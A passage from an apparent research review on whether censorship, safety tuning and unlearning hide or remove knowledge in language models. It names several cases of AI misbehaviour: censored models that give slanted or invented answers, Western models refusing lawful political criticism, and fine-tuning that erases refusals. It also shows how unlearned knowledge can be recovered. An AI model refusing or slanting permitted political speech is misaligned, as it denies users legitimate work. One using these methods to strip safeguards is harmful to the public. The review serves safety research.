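When Frank altered four models to suppress their political restrictions, three gave accurate answers, but the fourth invented facts in 72 per cent of cases. Frank attributes this to the model's factual knowledge being entangled with its censorship, but the alteration may have damaged recall in some other way. Either way, removing a restriction does not always leave the facts usable.

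Censored models also differ from most safety-tuned ones by often giving slanted or false answers instead of refusing. In one family of models, Frank found that refusals of political questions fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while slanted answers became more common. Anyone counting only refusals would have concluded that the censorship had ended. The slant scores are rough, because they came from an AI judge, and such judges agreed with a human only 54 to 57 per cent of the time on a related task.

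Refusals remain common in other Chinese models. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models on 145 political questions and found more refusals, shorter answers and more inaccuracies in the Chinese ones. CEIAS, a European research institute on Asia, puts the refusal rates at 30 to 60 per cent for the Chinese models and 0 to 3 per cent for the Western ones.

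Western models can also refuse lawful political criticism. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models with identical prompts about ten countries, five of which have restrictive speech laws. Some prompts requested flyers and poems criticising governments. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as if those laws applied to users in other countries. The researchers ran the tests from Australia. A poem criticising a government needs few facts, and a model that can write one about Chile can probably write one about Thailand. The prompts differed in the target of the criticism, so these refusals clearly depended on the request.

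Political censorship shows that models can withhold or misstate facts they have learned. But it is weak evidence about how much dangerous knowledge models retain when they refuse for safety reasons, because pretraining text describes the Tiananmen protests far more often than the details of making a weapon.

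## Whether safety tuning survives later training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model. A hospital, for example, may train one on medical questions. Such training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data contain nothing harmful. Some researchers take this as evidence that safety tuning is a thin layer over a model's knowledge, but the size of the effect varies greatly with how they train and test the model.

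### Refusals lost after harmless training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. They used the developers' assistant models and also copies to which they had given 10,000 more safety examples. GPT-4o mini then judged the models' replies to a standard set of harmful requests:

| Starting model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
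|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama assistant | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama with more safety tuning | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen assistant | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen with more safety tuning | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which understates it for Llama. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25, and the Llama assistant lost almost a third of its margin over guessing. After training on 5,000 examples it scored only 28, so few companies would want to use it, however it handled harmful requests.

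The damage was much smaller with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. After 100 examples, the Llama assistant gave harmful replies to 2.4 per cent of the requests and its MMLU score had barely changed. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8 per cent for Llama and 9.1 per cent for Qwen. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, and a larger loss after training on harmful replies.

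### Tests tied to a useful task

Trivial changes in procedure can alter the result of a safety test, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) of Canada's National Research Council found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same institution, argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings as a practitioner would, by how well the model performs the task it is being fine-tuned for.

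They used LoRA to train four small assistant models on tasks with checkable answers, trying several settings and making five passes through the data. For each task, they selected the most accurate version of the model. Llama Guard 3 judged its replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. The percentages of harmful replies were:

| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science reasoning | Science multiple choice | Yes-or-no reading questions |
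|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the training data, then largely recovered by the time the model was best at its task. The researchers could not explain this pattern. A study that stopped early would have reported the loss and missed the recovery.

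The two highest figures are probably misleading. Training on multiple-choice questions taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they sometimes answered harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The low figures for yes-or-no questions may be unreliable for the same reason.

The results also depended on the test prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked clearly safer than before on one collection of prompts and less safe on another. The Canadian results do not support the claim in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) that fine-tuning for capability inevitably makes a model less safe.

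Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested five models, based on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, that other developers had already adapted for medicine, law and finance. Given 100 plainly harmful requests, four of the models complied with at most one, and the fifth, a finance model, complied with 21. All five complied more often with harmful requests from their own fields, at rates from 8 to 72 per cent, but the study does not give the original models' rates for comparison.

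### Why unrelated training can weaken refusals

It is not obvious why training a model on mathematics should affect its refusals. If refusals depend on 1,000 directions in the space of a model's 8 billion weights, a random change to the weights would have, on average, only one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions, which should be too little to affect refusals.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out harmless in this sense and still drift into the sensitive directions. A toy model with two weights shows how. Weight a matters for mathematics, weight b matters for safety, and both start at zero. Let the loss on the mathematics task be:

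L = −a − c·a·b

At the start, only a change in a lowers the loss, so training leaves b alone. But once a has grown, changing b also lowers the loss, because of the term c·a·b. Early in training, after time t:

a ≈ t, b ≈ c·t²/2

If the harm to safety is λb²/2, it grows with training time t as λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16, so it may be too small to notice at first and then appear suddenly. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for early training.

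The proof assumes that the model starts with ideal safety behaviour, that a few sharply curved directions control this behaviour, and that the new task is coupled to those directions as a and b are here. Under these conditions, some loss is unavoidable. The theorem does not show that every mathematics dataset meets them, and it does not cover the later recovery in the Canadian experiments.

Another explanation is that models lose safety because particular training examples have gradients that oppose it. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama models on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. The rate of harmful replies still exceeded 50 per cent, so such conflict can worsen the loss of safety but isn't necessary for it.

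They also looked for the refusal inside the network by converting the hidden states at each layer into scores for words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. After harmless training, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that the training had outweighed the tendency to refuse without erasing it.

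Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's hidden state from the model before harmless training into the model after it, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal words. They conclude that the final layer causes the change in behaviour, but the test is weak evidence for this. Only the output step comes after that hidden state, so copying it carries over almost everything the earlier layers computed. In the medical version of Llama 2, Chhabra and colleagues found the refusal signal about a quarter weaker at layer 13, well before the end of the network, and traced the loss to still earlier layers.

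### The compression argument

Another account starts from the difference in size between pretraining data and safety data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives a token probability p, a compressor can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression. A model compressing several datasets together saves the most space by fitting the largest one well.

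Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. As D₃ grows, the model fits both older datasets less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor:

(rate of loss on D₂) = (|D₁| / |D₂|) × (rate of loss on D₁)

The bars denote size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the relation:

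F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

ΔKLᵢ is the change in the divergence between the model's predictions and dataset i. The same force F acts on both springs but stretches the soft one (the safety data) much further than the stiff one (the pretraining data). The tendency to return to the pretrained behaviour is called elasticity.

The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every token is either 0 or 1.
- The datasets are distinct and independent.
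- In each dataset, a few responses are very common and most are rare, following a Pareto distribution.
- The model learns from all three datasets together.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Developers train on the datasets one after another, and someone who fine-tunes a finished model usually includes none of its pretraining text, so the new loss doesn't penalize the model for fitting the larger dataset less well. The datasets are not independent either, because pretraining text also contains many refusals. The theorem gives a reason to expect safety tuning to be fragile, but its ratio can't be used to predict how much safety a real model will lose.

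In experiments, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and the other way round. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. This fits the theory, but training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. In another experiment, models with more safety tuning lost it faster when trained on unsafe replies, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Because the unsafe replies directly opposed the safety tuning, this result is weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples, proposing that those furthest from the safety-tuned model's own predictions do the most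 to return it to its earlier behavior.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the effect also works in the other direction. Models that they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on benign data. Their theory divides the change in a model's safety into the pull of the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current predictions. In its simplest form, the rebound is:

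R = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

Here p is the probability of a safe reply, aᵢ is the probability that a safe reply continues with token i, and bᵢ is the corresponding probability for an unsafe reply. Suppose p is 0.9 and unsafe replies have ten equally likely openings. If every safe reply opens with the same token, R is −0.89, a strong pull away from safety. If safe replies have four equally likely openings, R is only −0.215.

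The theory therefore predicts that later training will remove uniform refusals more easily than varied ones. In the experiments, models trained on a single refusal template lost safety faster than models trained on varied safe replies, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions. The researchers could not measure the rebound directly in models of this size, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm the mechanism.

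They also safety-tuned models, reversed the tuning until the models' safety scores were about the same as at the start, and then safety-tuned them again. Models that had received more safety tuning the first time relearned it faster. Some effect of the first tuning must therefore have survived the reversal without showing up in the safety score, because a model that had fully returned to its pretrained state should relearn at the same speed however much tuning it had received.

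### Restoring refusals

Lost refusals are often easy to restore. Guo and colleagues brought the rate of harmful replies back to zero with 10 safety examples after the 100-example training, and with 50 after the 5,000-example training. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase cut the rate in one Llama model from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent without any further training.

They infer that the model's internal representation of safety survived. The refusal phrase is poor evidence of this, because Qi and colleagues found that such phrases also sharply reduce harmful replies from base models, which have had no safety tuning. And the ten examples might have taught the model to refuse from scratch. The faster relearning that Huang and colleagues observed is better evidence that something remained.

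Developers can also extract safety behaviour in advance and put it back later. Chen and colleagues, who had reproduced Llama 2's refusals by training only an output layer, built a separate linear component for this purpose. It takes the base model's highest raw scores for the next token and predicts how the assistant's scores would differ:

(assistant's scores) − (base model's scores) ≈ W × (base model's highest scores)

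W is a table of weights learned by comparing the two models. Fine-tuning on a harmless-looking dataset undid the safety tuning of the Llama 2 7B assistant, which then gave harmful replies to 96 per cent of 100 test questions. The researchers had deliberately chosen the most damaging of the benign datasets from an earlier study. Adding the predicted differences to the assistant's scores reduced the rate of harmful replies to 8 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 46.6 to 45.6. After training on ordinary instructions instead, the rate was 20 per cent, and adding the predicted differences reduced it to 5 per cent.

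A linear component can be large. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so W written out in full would have about a billion entries. The training and test questions also came from the same collection, although no question appeared in both. The safety test again contained only harmful questions, so it could not detect over-refusal.

Chhabra and colleagues restored refusals by editing the weights directly. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction, r, from the original assistant and adds it to the output, h, of certain layers in the fine-tuned model:

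h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

Π keeps only the part of h that lies in directions active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose r is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. If Πh is (2, 1) for a harmful request and (0.1, 0) for a harmless one, the edit adds (1, 0) to the output for the first and only (0.05, 0) for the second. The refusal signal therefore grows mainly on harmful requests, and the method needs no retraining.

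| Fine-tuned model | Plain harmful requests, before → after | Harmful requests in its field, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The percentages are the share of requests the model complied with. Scores on tests of medical, legal and financial knowledge changed by at most 3.3 percentage points. The refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 points, but those instructions were unlikely to resemble harmful requests, so this was an easy test of over-refusal.

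### Fragile behaviour and separate layers

The quick loss and repair of safety tuning fit the idea that it is a thin layer. The strongest support comes from Chhabra and colleagues' result, in which one direction from the original model restored many refusals and left most other abilities intact. That result also fits the idea of shallow safety alignment.

But a behaviour that is easy to break and easy to repair may still depend on a complex mechanism. Both repair methods also relied on an intact assistant model, which supplied either the refusal direction or the scores to imitate. Their success shows that a simple correction can transfer much of the behaviour to a damaged model, but it doesn't show what determines which requests the original model refuses.

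If refusals were a separate layer, developers should be able to protect them during fine-tuning without hurting performance on the new task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which steers weight changes towards the difference between a base model and its assistant version. On mathematics, it halved Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful replies and lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points. On science reasoning, it lowered Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy by at least 8 points but improved both safety and accuracy in Qwen3 4B. Ponkshe and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They trained models on mathematics mixed with some harmful replies, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier post-training. This reduced both the models' harmfulness and their mathematical ability.

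People can also deliberately remove the safeguards from models whose weights are openly available. Models that never learned the dangerous material have proved harder to retrain for harmful uses, so protection that has to survive retraining may need to begin with the pretraining data.

None of these experiments measured dangerous knowledge, because the judges assessed whether a reply was harmful or compliant, not whether its facts were right. Harmless fine-tuning could provide a good test of that knowledge. If a model refused a question, then answered it correctly after training on data that contained nothing about the subject, its weights must already have held the fact, or enough related facts to work it out. Researchers would need to check the answers against known facts and compare them with the base model's.

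## Removing knowledge or leaving it out of training

Further training can make a model stop refusing, but it can't uncover a fact that the weights don't contain. Some researchers conclude that a fact is out of reach only if it is absent from the weights. Developers can try to keep it out by filtering the data before pretraining, or to remove it afterwards by unlearning. So far, filtering has come much closer to ensuring that the fact is absent.

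### How unlearning works

An unlearning method typically starts from two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. Ideally, the resulting model would match one pretrained without the forget set. Repeating pretraining is too expensive for a large model, so unlearning methods try to get the same result with a short period of further training.

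The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and makes the tokens in the forget set less likely. This often damages other knowledge as well, so later methods add a term that protects the retain set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which many studies use for comparison, works on hidden states instead of output probabilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe its two aims, which are to push the hidden states for forget text towards a random vector and to keep those for retain text as they were. In outline, the loss is:

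loss = |h(x_f) − c·u|² + α |h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|²

Here h(x_f) is the hidden state at a chosen layer for a token of forget text, h(x_r) is the hidden state at that layer for a token of retain text, and h₀(x_r) is the original model's hidden state for that same retain token. The vector u is the random direction, c sets how far along u the method pushes h(x_f), and α sets how strongly it protects the retain text.

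Suppose c·u is (6, 8) and the hidden state for a token of forget text is (1, 2). The first term is 5² + 6², or 61, and training lowers it by moving the hidden state towards (6, 8). If the same weight changes also move a hidden state for retain text from (3, 1) to (3, 1.5), the second term is 0.5²α, or 0.25α. With α at 100, that small movement adds 25 to the loss.

A model can satisfy this loss while retaining all the facts. Later layers can't make much use of a scrambled hidden state, but the weights that store the facts may have hardly changed.

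Researchers often measure the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

Random guessing scores 25 per cent on questions with four options, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. A model with a middling score may therefore know no biology. The researchers made a harder version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, they never show the model the options together, and instead compare the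 probability it gives to each answer separately.

### Suppressed, weakened or erased

A low score on WMDP after unlearning could mean several things. Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three outcomes:

- In behavioural suppression, the model no longer states the knowledge in reply to ordinary questions.
- In representation-level attenuation, the model's internal representations of the knowledge have become weaker.
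- In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

The survey by Sree Shankar and colleagues covers work up to mid-2026, mainly on gradient-based methods, and none of the families of methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting. Gradient ascent, for example, moves the weights along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and it leaves much of the underlying representation in place. Shankar and colleagues also argue that the outcome needed depends on the risk. Suppression may be enough to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting.

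Suppression alone would leave K, the measure of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues used, unchanged, while weakening the knowledge should lower K. If the model truly forgot the facts, K should fall to the level of a model that never saw them. That level could still be above one half, because some wrong answers are easy to rule out.

### Testing for erasure by relearning

Retraining a large model without the forget set is too expensive to do just for comparison, so researchers can instead test for erasure by relearning. They take a set of facts that unlearning should have removed and that don't imply one another, such as the exact years of unrelated events. They train the model on some of these facts and test it on the others. The training encourages the model to answer such questions again but gives it no information about the tested facts. If the model now gets those right, its weights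 must still have held them.

Suppose a model answered 70 per cent of the test questions correctly before unlearning and 30 per cent afterwards. If training on other facts raises the score to 62 per cent, it has restored 32 of the 40 percentage points lost. If the score stays near 30 per cent, there is no evidence from this test that the model retains the missing facts, although a different kind of training might restore them.

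Researchers have run this test on several unlearning methods, using facts that models had learned in pretraining. With every method, the models still had well over half their original accuracy on the held-out facts after the relearning step. By this measure, the methods worked much more like refusal training than like removal of the knowledge.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught a model by fine-tuning it after pretraining. Unlearning appeared to remove those. It isn't clear whether this was because the model had learned them late or because random birthdays are unconnected to anything else it knew. Either way, experiments that add invented facts to a pretrained model and then remove them may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

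The test depends on the facts being independent. If one fact helps a model guess another, a rising score could come from the new training itself. Sceptics have also suggested that unlearning might delete a body of knowledge but leave the model able to relearn it with a little training. That could explain why a model relearns a subject quickly, but not why it answers questions about unrelated facts that the new training never mentioned.

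Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much knowledge an unlearned model has recovered. In tests of six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, changing the models' hidden states raised the WMDP biology scores of two RMU-based versions from around 30 per cent to between 54 and 58 per cent. When those two versions explained the answers they had newly got right, only 40 to 47 per cent of the explanations supported the answer, and the rest contradicted it or had little to do with it.

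Unlearning itself caused part of this incoherence. Even for questions that the same versions had always answered correctly, only 60 to 63 per cent of the explanations supported the answer. These percentages are rough because the samples were small. But even if the explanations supported only 40 per cent of the recovered answers, that would be too many to fit the claim that the knowledge had gone.

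A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the subject being tested. A third version gained 28 points on WMDP after training on school mathematics, but it also gained 30 points on MMLU, so it had probably recovered from general damage rather than regained knowledge of biology in particular.

These tests also suggest that unlearning doesn't work by teaching refusal. In the one version where unlearning and refusal could be separated cleanly, switching off refusals didn't improve the biology score. Another version refused almost no harmful requests after unlearning, although the original model refused 98 per cent of them. Developers who use both unlearning and refusal training therefore need to check that unlearning hasn't weakened the refusals.

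### Reversed and indirect questions

Even as suppression, unlearning often fails when the question changes. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a test called SUITE around four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Salem witch trials. For each topic they chose 25 facts and asked about each one in three ways:

- A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
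- A reversed question supplies the fact and asks for the topic, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- An indirect question leaves out the topic's name, so the model has to identify the event from other clues, such as its date.

Every question came in 15 versions, ten of them paraphrases and five with a blank to fill in. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model gave it away in none of them. The researchers first unlearned the Challenger facts from Llama 3.2 3B using training questions from an earlier benchmark. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed:

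| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

NPO adapts DPO to treat the forgotten answers as rejected ones, and JensUn trains the model to give a refusal instead.

The direct questions already include paraphrases, so their results show that rewording alone brought back few of the facts. The large failures came from reversed and indirect questions. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that the direction of a question affected recall more than its wording did, although the problem there was that the model failed to recall the fact, and here it was that the model still recalled it.

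Better training data solved much of the problem for NPO but hardly helped RMU. When Peleg and colleagues used their own training questions, which include reversed ones, the share of facts that models revealed in answer to reversed questions fell from 92 per cent to zero with NPO. With RMU, it was still 96 per cent.

Unlearning can also impair answers to unrelated questions. One question asked for the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger", which has nothing to do with the disaster. The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning with the earlier training questions, the JensUn model answered that the word had no double L, and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

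Models trained on the new questions with JensUn, or with Peleg and colleagues' improved version of it, revealed none of the Challenger facts. Both methods teach the model to refuse, and SUITE scores only what the model writes. A perfect score therefore shows that those facts are very thoroughly suppressed, but they might all still be in the weights.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

Developers who remove hazardous biology usually want to keep the rest of biology. Most studies check for side effects with MMLU, but only a small part of MMLU is about biology and even less of it is about microbiology. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore extended WMDP with questions on safe subjects close to the hazardous ones. Their benchmark, WMDP++, has 100 of these boundary questions for biology and 100 for cybersecurity. For the 7-billion-parameter model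 Zephyr, the percentages of correct answers in biology were:

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 66 | 59 | 98 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 47 |
| ELM | 27 | 53 | 28 |
| NPO | 25 | 42 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 46 | 47 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 31 | 53 | 36 |

RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by only one point, but the model lost more than half of its correct answers on the boundary questions. SimNPO kept the most nearby knowledge but removed the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge. In both Zephyr and Llama 3 8B, every method that lowered the WMDP biology score below 35 per cent also lowered the boundary score below 50.

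A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the boundary questions. A human expert confirmed that the cybersecurity questions were correct and safe, but no expert checked the biology questions, so some may be wrong or too close to the hazardous material. Zephyr's score on the cybersecurity questions also fell by about half after RMU, from 96 to 46 per cent, which makes it less likely that flawed questions explain the drop in biology.

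Unlearning therefore often leaves hazardous facts in a model's weights, where a relearning test can detect them, while stopping the model from answering harmless questions about the same field. One would expect this if unlearning mostly disrupts how a model uses its knowledge of a subject rather than deleting particular facts.

### Leaving documents out

Data filtering avoids having to find facts in the weights, because developers only have to find them in the training text. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published the largest open test of the idea. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only which documents the models saw.

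Their filter first searched each document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology with possible links to weapons. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a second stage, where a small classifier labelled each document by whether it was, as a whole, about the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

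The strictest version of the filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A looser version used the classifier in the final part of training, where it removed 5 per cent of the documents, compared with 9.4 per cent for the strictest version.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50 per cent on the public WMDP biology questions. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version that doesn't show models the answer options together. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, including the non-biology parts of MMLU.

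O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is further training that turns a model's hidden states on harmful text away from their original directions. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better when the model couldn't compare the options.

The researchers then trained the models on biology text of the kind the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. If the filtered models had contained that knowledge in suppressed form, the Wikipedia training should have restored some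 of it.

This is the best evidence that leaving knowledge out of training limits retrieval in a way that suppressing it doesn't, but it has weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much for someone who already has the equipment and skill to run a hundred. They think good training text may be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size and weren't trained as assistants.

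The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and added the results to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at spotting which answers looked right.

Filtering doesn't work equally well for everything. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour after safety tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, so it can pick up such behaviour from almost any text. A specialised fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them has little chance to learn it.

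### Leaving out single tokens

A document about cheese may contain a sentence about disease, and a document-level filter has to keep or drop the whole document. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons to be useful in such a test, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

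The researchers trained a classifier to mark medical tokens and used its labels in two ways. In the milder version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces each medical token before it reaches the model.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

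In the 1.8-billion-parameter model, replacing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text equally well. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them very low probabilities even where it could have recognised the right answer. But Rathi and Radford also gave the 1.8-billion-parameter models two sets of medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored close to chance. When asked to write answers, one filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores on other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a small drop in biology.

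Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained on text with medical tokens replaced refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which would let it recognise medical questions without knowing much about medicine. If so, training meant to produce safety refusals had produced something closer to knowledge refusals. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

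### Parts that developers can switch off

Filtering needs accurate labels, and a missed document goes into the same weights as everything else. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced selective gradient masking, which gives unwanted knowledge a place of its own in the network. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

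1. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
2. Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
3. Text without a confident label trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method can work even when some of the text on a subject is unlabelled. Such text can change any weight, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the subject, it changes them more than the others. The researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens.

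They also used selective gradient masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million. A model trained with strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 92 million too, but it lost more useful knowledge. Selective gradient masking made training on general subjects about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

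*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer. Text on virology trains the virology modules and, some of the time, the shared network. The developer can later switch the virology modules on for an approved laboratory and off for everyone else.

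In an 800-million-parameter model, the researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. One training run gave about the same results as five separate models trained on different filtered texts. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A more familiar approach, training a separate set of LoRA weights on each subject after the main training, did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, but worse when the researchers switched on several subjects together.

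GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no label. Roland and colleagues found that the filtered model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the GRAM model. So when labels are missing, putting knowledge in a removable part of the model can work better than trying to exclude it. But the GRAM model still kept considerable ability on the restricted subjects.

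These models do learn the unwanted knowledge, so their weights contain it until someone deletes or switches off the relevant part. They are therefore more like a database from which an administrator can drop a table. The comparison holds only to the extent that the knowledge stays in its own part, and Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate subjects that overlap heavily.

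### Active suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that adding suppression to filtering helped a lot, which suggests that the absence of the data is not all that matters. They removed the most medical 20 per cent of the pretraining text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which repeatedly made the model worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else.

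They measured how much medical text each finished model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

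Suppression during pretraining raised the requirement about twentyfold, compared with threefold in the smallest model, and had little effect on how well the model predicted general text. Suppression might have worked less well after pretraining, since RMU, which is applied then, raised the requirement much less, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

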